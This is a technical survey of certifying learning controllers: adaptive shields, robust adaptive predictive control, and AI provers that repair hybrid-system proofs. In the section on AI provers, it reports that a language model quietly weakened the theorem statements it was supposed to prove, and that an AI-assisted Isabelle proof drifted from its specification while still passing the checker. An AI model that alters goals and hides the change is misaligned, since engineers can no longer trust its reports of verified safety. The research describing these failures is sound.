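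The experiment tested how a system can learn safely when the initial set of models contains the true one. The theorem already rules out crashes in that case, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works and that the restrictions still leave room to learn. It provides no evidence about what happens when the true model is missing. The researchers used discretised versions of the models and translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C code into Python. An existing verified compiler for hybrid programs would have avoided errors from both steps, but they used a Python prototype for convenience.

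In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. When the car finished the first task, the system restored the full set of models for the second. The system could widen the set during operation without a new proof because the designers had already proved every model in it. Doing this is safe only if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next.

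*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same logic to existing driving software. It models a vehicle following waypoints as a loop of control steps and continuous motion, and states safety and liveness properties for this model.

### Whether AI provers make rechecks cheaper

The library's updates help only with revisions that its designers anticipated. For any other revision, someone has to find a new proof, and AI systems are starting to do this for hybrid programs. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write scripts for the prover KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a script, KeYmaera X runs it, and GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before trying again. This method proved all five test problems, including one about a train with air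 brakes, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When GPT-5 received the full record of its attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

The researchers tried each problem twice, running four attempts in parallel each time. Nine of the ten trials found a proof, each taking 17 to 47 minutes and costing $2 to $7. The tenth used up its $12 budget. One problem concerns the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, and a human expert reportedly needed three days to prove it by hand. An engineer revising a model between deployments can easily wait an hour. But a controller that makes ten decisions a second would make at least 10,000 before the proof was ready, so it would still need a fallback or an older certificate that remained valid.

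A revision that widens the model may also require a new controller. In a separate test, the same researchers had GPT-5 propose control policies, which a solver or KeYmaera X then checked. GPT-5 succeeded on four of the five problems, for $0.70 to $5.50 each. The policies are symbolic, so one solution can cover a train of any weight, and some later revisions may require only a substitution.

This is the effort needed to write proofs from scratch, and adapting an existing proof could take less. But a proof script can fail even when the claim it proved is still true. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote programs without changing what they did and reran the old proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. When they moved a program's code into a helper function, 2% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 10% to 25% of those from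 three specialised AI provers. The human-written proofs came with the benchmark, and nobody had designed them to withstand changes. Among the eligible failures caused by this move, editing a single name repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones.

In every case, Lean had separately proved that the old and new programs gave the same results. That proof would have been enough to transfer the original guarantee to the new program, but the experiment withheld it. Engineers can likewise sometimes avoid repairing a proof script by proving that the revised model allows no new behavior and applying the inclusion rule.

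Larger repairs are harder. *VerusWeave* (2026) tested AI agents on proofs about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and can interfere with each other. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents repaired 75% to 85% of isolated gaps but only 29% to 47% of whole modules, where several repairs have to fit together. Changing one constant in a model may be closer to repairing an isolated gap, and adding a moving obstacle may be closer to repairing a whole module. *ProofCoder* (2026) also found that local repairs were important to its prover's success.

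*Event-B Agent* (2026) uses a language model to repair a system model and its proof together, much as Fulton and Platzer's updates change both together. It reruns all the proofs after each change to the system model so that it does not count an invalidated proof as a success. This catches broken proofs, but not valid proofs that now prove the wrong thing.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) found that the language model sometimes made the statements it was supposed to prove easier, without reporting the change. Repairs were also slow, and fixing one error often introduced another. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a proof about a two-tank control system, developed with help from ChatGPT. All 16 files still passed the proof checker, but a later comparison with the original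 outline showed that definitions, assumptions and claims had changed.

Locking every definition would prevent this, but revising a world model means changing some definitions on purpose. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI's Codex helped extend a proof about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory, to kinds of data that the original proof excluded. The report points out that people need to read only the theorem statements and the definitions they use, which are much shorter than the whole proof script. *ProofPatch* (2026) aims to reduce this work further by recording which Lean statements people have reviewed and tracking whether later changes affect those reviews.

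With AI repair, people may have to review the changed definitions after every revision. Each of Fulton and Platzer's updates changes the model in the same way every time, so engineers can review it once and reuse it, though they still have to check the values supplied for each use.

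## One proof for a range of parameter values: adaptive shields

Fulton and Platzer's simplest update puts a new number into an old proof and produces a matching new controller. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for that step. Its controller contains adjustable bounds on the unknown quantities, and engineers prove once, before deployment, that it is safe for every value within those bounds. During operation, measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield then permits more actions. Because the bounds cover a continuous range, the true value cannot fall between candidates, as it can with a finite set of models.

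### A train with an uncertain response to its controls

In one of the paper's examples, a learning agent drives a train by commanding an acceleration u between −B (full braking) and A. The train's actual acceleration is

> a = θu + φ

where θ is positive and measures how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant disturbance. The system doesn't know either number exactly. It keeps a lower bound θ_lo and an upper bound θ_hi on θ, and an upper bound φ_hi on φ.

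In the worst case for braking, the train responds weakly and the disturbance pushes it forward. The guaranteed braking rate is therefore

> b = θ_lo·B − φ_hi

Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s². Then b is 0.5 m/s². If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.7, b rises to 0.6 m/s². The first section used these two braking rates, which give stopping distances from 20 m/s of 400 m and 333 m.

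The loop invariant is that the train has room to stop at the guaranteed braking rate b. If x is its position, v its speed and e the stopping point, this means x + v²/(2b) ≤ e. The controller decides at least once every T seconds. Before accepting a command, the shield computes how far the train could travel and how fast it could be moving by the next decision, and checks that the invariant would still hold. If not, the shield applies full braking.

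For example, let T be one second and θ_hi be 1.2, and suppose the agent commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² while travelling at 20 m/s. The train could gain up to 0.7 m/s before the next decision. With b at 0.5, the shield accepts the command only if at least 449 m remain. With b at 0.6, it needs only 377 m. (For a command to brake gently, a weak response is the dangerous one, so the check has to use θ_lo instead of θ_hi.)

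Unlike the certificate in the first section, this one still applies when the train uses a higher measured braking rate to delay braking, because the engineers have proved four statements for all values of θ and φ and all bounds that are true of them:

- If the invariant holds, the train has not passed the stopping point.
- Every permitted command keeps the invariant true until the next decision.
- At least one command is always permitted.
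- Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.

They also prove that each rule for calculating a bound from measurements is correct. The agent can then change its policy any number of times, as long as the shield checks every command.

For the four case studies in the paper, this approach produced 32 statements to prove. The prover KeYmaera X proved 27 of them with at most a trivial hint, and an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. Rechecking all the proofs takes about two minutes. A revision during operation takes much less computation because it involves only arithmetic. In simulation, the shield added between 0.4 and 2.4 milliseconds per step, including the time to update the bounds.

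### Why new data may only tighten the bounds

The last statement in the list, the *monotonicity requirement*, is that new knowledge may never turn a state the shield classified as safe into an unsafe one. A revision that lowered θ_lo from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce b to 0.4, the value at which the train in the first section ran out of room to stop. The shield could then no longer prove any command safe.

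The algorithm avoids this situation by replacing a bound only when the new value is tighter. Ignoring looser values is correct if θ is constant, because a lower bound of 0.6 that was true yesterday is still true today. A later estimate of 0.5 may come from fewer or noisier measurements.

But if the brakes wear, ignoring looser bounds is dangerous. Suppose θ falls to 0.55 while φ stays at 0.1. The real braking rate is now 0.45 m/s², and the train needs 444 m to stop from 20 m/s. The shield still assumes 0.5 m/s² and lets the train delay braking until 400 m remain, so the train passes its stopping point at about 6 m/s. New measurements might support only a lower bound of 0.5 on θ, but the algorithm discards that bound because it is looser than the existing one. The safety theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that each unknown constant stays constant. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding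 by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates its shield as it learns the probabilities of different outcomes, also assumes a static environment.

Crossed bounds on θ might also reveal worn brakes. With enough measurements, the upper bound could fall to 0.58 while the lower bound stayed at 0.6. The bounds cannot both be true, so either one of the estimates was wrong by chance or θ has changed. The published algorithm does not test for crossed bounds, but designers could add such a test as a runtime monitor with almost no extra computation. The test alone would not make the train safe, because the train might rely on the wrong bound before the two cross.

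The certificate covers models of the form a = θu + φ. If the brakes fade as they heat up, so that the response is no longer a straight line, no values of θ and φ describe the train. Engineers then have to write a new model and prove its controller safe.

### Estimates that loosen as the train moves

Some quantities do change during operation, and the paper includes that change in the model. In its second train example, the slope of the track is unknown and varies from place to place. The train's acceleration is a + f(x), where a is the commanded acceleration and f(x) is the effect of the slope at position x (positive when the train runs downhill). The designers assume that f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k per metre.

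Suppose the system has established that f is at most y at the train's current position. After the train moves d metres, the system can conclude only that f is at most y + kd. The model includes this loosening as an equation, y′ = kv, so the safety proof accounts for it in advance. New measurements can still only tighten the estimate, so the monotonicity requirement still holds.

The settings of one case study show how much a local estimate can help. Full braking is 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s², k is 0.0025 m/s² per metre and the train travels at 30 m/s. Without measurements, the slope might cancel 3 of the 4 m/s², so the train could need up to 450 m to stop. Suppose measurements show that the slope's effect f is at most 0.2 m/s² at the train's current position. Over those 450 m, f can grow by at most 1.125 m/s², to 1.325 m/s². The train therefore brakes at 2.675 m/s² or more and stops within about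 168 m.

If the train travels another 200 m at the same speed without a new measurement, its limit on f rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the guaranteed stopping distance grows to 207 m. After 670 m, the estimate is no better than F.

The proof shows that an emergency stop remains safe even though the estimate gets looser during the stop, when the train is relying on it. Each metre travelled adds k to the limit on f, but under full braking it also shortens the worst-case remaining distance by at least one metre. The largest slope effect that the train might meet before stopping therefore never increases.

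The paper's aircraft example loosens its estimates of another aircraft's speed and altitude as time passes. Engineers could treat brake wear similarly, by letting θ vary with time and assuming a maximum rate of wear. They would need evidence for that maximum rate, and a sudden brake failure would still violate the assumption.

### Spending a fixed error budget

Measurements contain noise, so a bound calculated from them might be false. The designers choose the total risk of a false bound that they will accept, for example one in a million. This total is the *error budget*, which the paper calls the safety budget. Each statistical inference uses up part of it, and the system skips any inference that needs more than what remains.

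In the slope example, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system corrects each reading for the distance travelled since, and then averages n readings. To get an upper limit on f that is false with probability at most ε, it adds a margin of

> σ·z/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For an ε of one in 100 million, z is about 5.6.

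The best number of readings to average depends on the track and the sensor. In one of the paper's settings, σ is 1 m/s², F is 2.5 and k is 0.00001. A single reading needs a margin of 5.6 m/s², which is worse than using F. Averaging 25 readings taken 30 m apart reduces the margin to 1.1, and the correction for distance adds less than 0.01. In another setting, σ is 0.001 and k is 0.002. One reading at the current position needs a margin of less than 0.01, whereas averaging 25 readings would add 0.72 for distance.

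Feng and colleagues use an *inference policy* to decide when to make an inference, which readings to include and how much of the budget to use. Designers can write it by hand or train it by reinforcement learning. A poor inference policy may waste the budget and leave the shield too cautious, but it cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the system enforces two restrictions.

The inference policy can use the position and time of each reading, but not its value. Otherwise it could take 100 readings and keep the most favourable one. If each resulting bound had a one in 100 million chance of being false, the chance for the selected bound would be almost one in a million. The system also never reuses a reading in a later control cycle. The train's next position can depend on the values of earlier readings, so a policy that selected old readings by position might indirectly be selecting them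 by value. The system can, however, reuse a bound it has already derived without using more of the budget, since the budget already includes the risk that the bound is false.

The safety theorem assumes that the environment matches the model, that the initial bounds are true and that the initial state satisfies the invariant. Under these assumptions, the system remains safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error budget. The probability that at least one inference produces a false bound is at most the sum of the individual risks, which cannot exceed ε. If all the bounds are true, the offline proof shows that every state is safe.

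The guarantee does not weaken over time, unlike the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from the first section. That bound allows for a new model error at every step, whereas this theorem assumes the form of the model is correct and allows only for errors in estimating its unknown parameters. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour per step, so the expected total can keep growing for as long as the system runs.

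Once the budget is used up, the system can no longer tighten its bounds with new readings, but it can keep operating under the same guarantee. The train with unknown θ and φ keeps its last bounds. The train on the unknown slope loses precision as it moves onto new track and eventually falls back on F. If it runs on a fixed circuit, it can still use the limits it derived for places it has already passed.

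When a system works in many different environments, the designers can reset the bounds and the budget at the start of each episode, but the risks add up across episodes. With a budget of one in 10 million per episode, the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes is at most one in 1,000. Over a million episodes, such as train journeys, it could be as high as 10%. To keep it to 1% or less, an operator would have to reduce the budget for each journey to one in 100 million.

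All of these figures depend on the noise model. Suppose σ is 1 m/s², but the sensor also always underestimates f by 0.3 m/s². With 100 readings and ε set to one in 100 million, the real chance of a false bound is about 0.5%. With 400 readings, it is about 65%, because the margin has shrunk below the sensor's bias. Collecting more data therefore makes a false bound more likely, and the error budget does not account for this.

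### Simulated trains, a river crossing and an aircraft

Feng and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on four simulated tasks. They compared an adaptive shield with a fixed shield, which never tightens its bounds, and with no shield. The results below are averages over three training runs. Training lasted 80,000 steps for the hill route and 400,000 for the other tasks, and each test lasted 10,000 steps. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

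| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill route | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
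| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed, in training or in testing. As in Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment, this was expected, because the simulations satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The scores are more informative, because the theorem does not cover how much a shield reduces performance. Agents with the adaptive shield scored better than those with the fixed one in every task, and in most cases they scored close to the agent without a shield.

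On the hill route, a train starts 1,000 m from a station and has to stop within the last 100 m. It earns 10 points for stopping there and loses 0.05 for each second it takes. If every run succeeds, a score of 7.0 means about 60 seconds per run, compared with about 90 for the fixed shield.

The hill route also shows how much the results depend on the statistical method. The sensor error is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and the main version calculates its margins with Hoeffding's inequality. For 20 readings and an ε of one in a million, this gives a margin of about 0.35 m/s². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise, gives a margin of about 39 m/s², far above the 3 m/s² that the shield assumes anyway. The version using it scored 5.4, no better than the fixed shield. A simpler rule based on the maximum error could have done well here, because one reading plus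 0.3 m/s² is a guaranteed upper limit on the slope at that position and uses none of the budget.

On varied tracks, the agent learned its own inference policy and scored 9.1 with either sensor. A policy that made an inference at every step scored 9.6 with the precise sensor but only 6.4 with the noisy one. Waiting 20 steps between inferences scored 8.5 and 8.7, respectively. The learned policy was slightly behind the best fixed schedule with the precise sensor and slightly ahead with the noisy one. These scores include a reward for leaving some of the budget unspent, so they don't measure speed alone.

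In the river task, the unknown quantity is part of the safety requirement. A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know, and it can detect the bridge only from within 5 m with its lamp on. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never be certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. It stayed safely on the bank for all 50 steps, and its score of −5.0 is the penalty for doing so.

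The aircraft task is based on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. The other aircraft may or may not follow the system's rules, and the agent can use a gentler manoeuvre if it knows the other aircraft will comply. Two checks, a radio call and an analysis of the flight path, each wrongly report compliance with a probability of one in 10,000. The error budget is one in 10 million per encounter, so one positive report is not enough. If the checks are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 100 million, which is within the budget. But if even 1% of the radio check's errors also caused an error in the flight path analysis, that chance would rise to one in a million, ten times the budget. Without a shield, the agent failed to keep the required separation in about one encounter in ten, even after training.

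The researchers varied the size of the budget. With the noisy sensor on varied tracks, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes in training, more than the 94 without a shield, although the number varied widely between runs. With a budget of one in 1,000, the average was 0.3, and with one in 100,000 there were no crashes. On the hill route, there were no crashes even with a budget of 1, which guarantees nothing, so the theorem's bound can be far above the actual risk. A small budget can also lower performance. In the aircraft task, raising the budget from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 increased the score from 6.6 to 8.9, still without a crash.

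### When the safety requirement changes

New data can also change the safety requirement while the model of the system's movement stays the same. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. A new obstacle can make a safe state unsafe, which the monotonicity requirement forbids, so this method needs another way to keep the robot safe. It divides the area that the robot can see into cells and computes a shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell contained an obstacle. Even the coarsest grid has 400 cells, which allow 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of obstacles, too many to prepare for individually. When the robot sees obstacles, the system keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. It then repeatedly removes any action that could lead to a state where no permitted action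 remains. If the new shield does not cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one until a new shield does. The old shield remains valid because it treated everything outside the robot's view as unsafe and the method assumes that obstacles do not move. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. An update can still take longer than the 0.1 seconds between the robot's decisions, but the robot can use the old shield in the meantime. In simulation, the robot sometimes got stuck because the shield left it no safe way to make progress.

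## Shrinking the set of possible parameters: robust adaptive predictive control

A model predictive controller chooses its actions by planning with the model, so the inclusion rule does not protect it when the model changes. But control engineers have developed a certificate that stays valid when measurements narrow the set of possible parameters. It guarantees that the controller will always have a safe plan, whichever plan it chooses.

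### Planning a few steps ahead

At each step, a model predictive controller measures the current state and uses the model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, subject to limits on the states and actions. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the new state.

A plan that is safe over its horizon can still lead to an accident after the horizon ends. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, and its brakes deliver 6 m/s². If it plans two seconds ahead, full braking looks safe, because the car covers only 28 m in that time. But it needs 33 m to stop, so it will hit the wall shortly afterwards.

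To rule this out, designers prove *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the controller has a safe plan now, it will also have one at the next step. They usually require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region where a simple controller is known to keep the system within its limits forever. For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is at rest short of the wall, which would have forced it to start braking earlier.

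A *robust* controller needs a plan that works for every disturbance and every parameter value the model allows. It therefore predicts a *tube*, a sequence of ranges, one for each step, that contain every state the system might reach. A robust *adaptive* controller also uses measurements to rule out parameter values, which narrows the tube and allows less conservative plans.

### Ruling out parameter values

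*Set-membership estimation* keeps every parameter value that is consistent with the data and with an assumed bound on the disturbances. For example, suppose a system follows the equation

> next x = θx + u + w

where x is the state, u is the action and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The parameter θ is an unknown constant between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller applies u = 0 at x = 1 and observes that the next x is 1.2. Since θ = 1.2 − w, θ must be between 1.1 and 1.3.

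Suppose the controller later applies the same action in the same state and observes 0.8, which implies that θ is between 0.7 and 0.9. No value fits both observations, so at least one assumption was false. A disturbance may have exceeded 0.1, θ may have changed, or the equation may have the wrong form.

Observations constrain θ less when the state is closer to zero. An observation at state x confines θ to an interval of width 0.2/|x|. At x = 0.1 the width is 2, which is wider than the initial interval. A controller that holds the state near zero may therefore learn almost nothing about θ.

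In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020), the controller predicts how much each action would narrow the parameter set and how much that would improve its worst-case performance. In a simulation with two unknown parameters, this exploration reduced the total control cost by 25% to 30%. It does not weaken the safety guarantee, because every plan must still be safe for all remaining parameter values. But it makes the optimisation harder, and the average solver time rose from 0.042 seconds to between 0.89 and 1 second.

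The disturbance bound also limits what the controller can learn. If real disturbances never exceed 0.05 but the designers assume 0.1, observations at x = 1 can never narrow the interval for θ below a width of 0.1. The set still contains the true value, so this error only reduces performance. A bound that is too small is more dangerous because the set can then exclude the true value. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020) proves that the set shrinks to the true value with probability 1 under conditions that include an exact disturbance bound and sufficiently varied actions.

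### Why a safe plan survives each update

In the example, suppose x must stay between −4 and 4, and u between −1.6 and 1.6. The designers choose the interval from −1 to 1 as the terminal set, with the controller u = −x. From any state in this set, the next state is (θ − 1)x + w. Its size is at most 0.6 for every θ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the system never leaves the terminal set.

At x = 1, the controller plans to apply u = 0 and then u = −x. The state will be between 0.4 and 1.6 after one step and between −0.9 and 0.9 after two, which is inside the terminal set. The controller applies u = 0, observes x = 1.2 and narrows θ to between 1.1 and 1.3. The rest of the old plan still works, because applying u = −x now leads to a state between 0.02 and 0.46, within the range that the old plan predicted. The controller then adds one step of the terminal controller to restore the plan to its full length.

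Parsi et al. and Lu et al. prove the general result as follows. Suppose that at time t the controller has a plan of N actions that is safe for every parameter value in the current set. The tube consists of the ranges X₀, X₁, …, X_N, and X_N lies in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies the first action. The true parameter is in the set and the disturbance is within its bound, so the new state is in X₁.
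2. The new observation can only remove parameter values. The remaining N − 1 actions were safe for every value in the old set, so they are safe for every value in the new one.
3. These actions bring the system into X_N. The terminal controller then keeps it in the terminal set for one more step, whichever of the remaining values is correct.
4. The remaining actions and this extra step form a safe plan of N actions.

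If the disturbance bound is correct, no observation can rule out the true parameter, so the same argument applies at every later step. The controller can replace the shifted plan with a better one, but the guarantee does not depend on finding one.

The second step of the proof applies the inclusion rule to a fixed plan. The third step requires a terminal set that remains valid as the parameter set shrinks, much like the monotonicity requirement for adaptive shields. The example meets this requirement automatically because the designers checked the terminal controller for every θ between 0.5 and 1.5.

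The proof also shows that if the optimiser is too slow, the controller can continue with the old plan, which remains safe under the revised model, and then use the terminal controller for as long as necessary. However, the guarantee applies only if a safe plan exists at the start for the whole initial set, so the controller cannot rely on future measurements to make an unsafe start safe.

### Why some methods fix the shape of the parameter set

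Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, centre the tube on the path predicted using the parameter value in the middle of the set. When the set shrinks, its middle usually moves, and the predicted path moves with it. The new tube might then extend outside the old one, where the old plan gives no guarantee.

They prevent this by requiring the set to be a *hypercube*, whose sides are all the same length, and by placing each new hypercube inside the old one. The center can then move along each axis by at most half the reduction in side length. The proof shows that the tube shrinks by at least enough to offset this movement, so the new tube always fits inside the old one.

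A hypercube can waste information because its sides must be equal. Suppose two parameters each have an uncertainty range of width 1, and the data narrow the first range to 0.2. The hypercube still needs sides of length 1 to cover the second parameter, so it does not shrink. The method also uses only a window of recent observations, so it can lose what it learned about the first parameter. Köhler and colleagues point out that a box with sides of different lengths could make the controller less cautious without extra computation, but their proof does not cover such boxes.

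*Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler, 2022) removes this restriction by letting the optimiser choose the parameter value on which to centre the tube. After an update, the proof can reuse the old value, so the predicted path stays the same and the tube around it can only shrink. The chosen value may be one that the data have ruled out, since it serves only as a reference point. The parameter set can then be any polytope, a shape with flat faces.

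An unrestricted polytope can gain faces with each observation, which makes planning slower. Lu and colleagues therefore fix the number of faces and their directions in advance, and use the data to move each face inwards. This keeps the optimisation problem the same size while still allowing the set to change its proportions.

### Computing time and caution

Adapting the model need not add much computing time to robust planning. Köhler and colleagues simulated a controller that planned 14 steps ahead to move a weight on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping. Updating the parameter set increased computing time by about 2% and clearly improved how well the weight followed its target.

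The method of computing the tube mattered far more. The researchers compared several methods on the same predicted path. A smaller tube leaves more room for the plan within the limits, so the controller is less cautious.

| Method | Variables | Inequality constraints | Tube size at end of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive control, ignoring uncertainty | 14 | 84 | – |
| Simplified version of Köhler and colleagues' method | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
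| Köhler and colleagues' method | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Tube whose faces move separately | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Tube with extra variables for every corner | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |

The most precise method reduced the tube by about 14% compared with Köhler and colleagues' method, but used about 600 times as many variables. The researchers warn that these trade-offs depend strongly on the problem.

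Nonlinear systems require much more computation. Sasfi and colleagues simulated a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with wind and an unknown mass. At first, the controller could not find a safe path through a narrow gap between obstacles, so it planned a longer route. After the first update reduced the parameter set by 42%, the controller could plan a path through the gap.

One iteration of the solver took 60 milliseconds with adaptation, 55 without it and 4 for a controller that ignored uncertainty. A plan usually takes several iterations, and three would exceed the 150 milliseconds between control steps. The code ran in Matlab on a laptop, so a faster implementation might keep up. A simpler way of calculating the tube cut the time for the non-adaptive controller to 20 milliseconds, with an error of less than 5% in the tube.

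The safety theorem covers the quadrotor's whole flight, but the simulation enforced the limits only at the control steps. At its maximum forward speed of 2 m/s, the quadrotor can travel 0.3 m between steps. The initial uncertainty was also small, with an error of only 1% allowed in the inverse of the mass. The researchers say that much larger uncertainty could leave the controller without a safe plan. Even so, their method was far less cautious than a standard linear design, which would have needed a safety margin of more than 100 m by the end of the plan.

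### Parameters that drift

The proof so far assumes constant parameters. If they drift, old observations can become misleading, like the brake measurements in the previous section. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski, 2017) therefore assumes a maximum rate of change, as the adaptive shield does for track slope. At every step, it loosens the constraint from each old observation before adding the new one.

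Suppose θ can change by up to 0.05 per step. The first observation in the example put θ between 1.1 and 1.3. One step later, θ could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.35, and after two steps anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4. If the conflicting observation of 0.8 comes five steps after the first, values from 0.85 to 0.9 fit both, but if it comes after one step, no value fits both.

The parameter set can now grow, so the second step of the earlier proof no longer works as written. To fix this, a controller planning ten steps ahead accounts for the growth by using a wider parameter set for each successive step, as though it would receive no more data. Any set it later calculates for one of those steps will lie inside the set it predicted, so the old plan remains safe even when the current set is larger than the last one.

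The last step of each plan has to work for the entire initial set of parameters, whatever the controller has learned. This makes the controller more cautious, though Tanaskovic and colleagues say a longer horizon reduces the effect. Their method also requires a system that is stable without control, which excludes the example above when θ exceeds 1. Köhler and colleagues describe a similar extension of their own method without this requirement, and report that its limits on states and actions still hold under slow drift.

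When the parameter drifts, the controller can also lose information. If it holds x near zero in the example, new observations add little information while the bounds from old ones loosen, so the interval from 1.1 to 1.3 would expand to the full initial interval within 12 steps. To keep its tube narrow, the controller would have to keep moving the system enough to produce informative data.

Tanaskovic and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of three connected water tanks whose valves changed over time. Their controller kept the water levels within the limits, while a second controller, which estimated the parameters with more weight on recent data, let the levels exceed them. The test favoured the robust method because the simulated noise stayed within the assumed bounds, and because the other controller ignored uncertainty and treated the limits as soft.

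### When no parameter value is left

An abrupt change, such as a valve fault in the water tanks, can leave the parameter set empty. Tanaskovic and colleagues suggest treating an empty set as a sign of a fault and restarting the estimation from the initial set.

The alarm may come late, though. Suppose θ is really 1.2, and a gust produces a disturbance of 0.25 when the assumed maximum is 0.1. At x = 1 and u = 0, the next state is 1.45, so the controller narrows its range for θ to between 1.35 and 1.5. This set excludes the true value but is not empty. Another observation at x = 1 would probably make it empty. At x = 0.1, however, most observations would be consistent with the false interval, and the controller could keep using it for a long time.

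Restarting is also a widening revision, and the feasibility proof does not cover it. Suppose the set contains no θ above 1.3 and the controller has let the state reach 3.5. Applying the strongest action, u = −1.6, would bring the state down to 3.05 or less. An observation then rules out every value in the set, and the controller restarts with values of θ up to 1.5. Even if it applies the strongest action at every step, the state could now rise to 3.75 and then to 4.125, beyond the limit of 4, so the controller has no safe plan for the restored set.

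If θ is as high as 1.5, the strongest action can stop the state from rising further only when the state is at most 3. Designers who want every restart to be safe could therefore keep the state between −3 and 3 at all times, even when a wider range appears safe based on the measurements. The controller could still use what it has learned to choose better actions within that range, but not to operate outside it.

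## Rechecking learned Markov models as their probabilities change

Adaptive shields and robust predictive controllers rely on limits that the system should never cross, but for many systems, engineers can promise only that failure is unlikely. Such a certificate depends on probabilities estimated from data, and each new batch of data changes the estimates. A computer can then recheck the certificate without human help, and the main difficulty is finishing the calculation in time.

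### Probabilities known only within a range

A *Markov decision process* is a model with a set of states and actions. In each state the policy picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. An *interval* Markov decision process gives each of these probabilities as a range, such as 0.5% to 1%. This is a simple case of the world models in the first section.

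A certificate for an interval model gives an upper limit on the chance of failure that holds for every choice of probabilities within the ranges. The verifier computes this limit by working backwards from the end. For each state and action, it gives every outcome its minimum probability and then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. Suppose an action leads to failure with probability 1% to 3%, to a damaged state with 10% to 30% and to a normal state with 70% to 90%. The chance of later failure is 20% from the damaged state and 5% from the normal one. The minimums add up to 81%. Of the remaining 19 percentage points, 2 raise failure to its maximum and 17 go to the damaged state. The worst-case chance of failure is 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.119.

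By the inclusion rule, the certificate survives any revision that only tightens the ranges, as long as the policy stays the same.

Consider a mission of ten steps that must fail with probability at most 0.10. If each step fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before, the mission fails with probability at most

> 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p at 0.010, the bound is 0.096, and the certificate holds. If new data raise p to 0.012, the bound is 0.114, and the certificate fails. An eight-step version of the mission would still pass, with a bound of 0.092, so the system could switch to it if its designers had prepared it.

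### Storing the answer as a formula

Anyone who has stored the mission's formula can recheck the certificate by substituting the new p. Solving the formula in advance reduces the recheck to a single comparison. The bound reaches 0.10 when p is about 0.0105, so the certificate remains valid for any revised p up to that value.

*Parametric model checking* derives such formulas automatically. The engineer writes symbols in place of the uncertain probabilities, and the tool returns the chance of success or failure as a ratio of two polynomials in those symbols. For example, if a program calls a web service that succeeds with probability p₁ and, when it fails, tries another that succeeds with probability p₂, the program's chance of success is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

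These formulas can become very large. *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson, 2018) analysed a currency-trading system with six components. When each component could use any of three interchangeable services and retry after a failure, the standard tool Storm produced a formula with 285,425 arithmetic operations for the chance of success. Drawing one graph from it took 8.2 hours. For other designs with three services per component, Storm produced no formula within a 15-minute limit.

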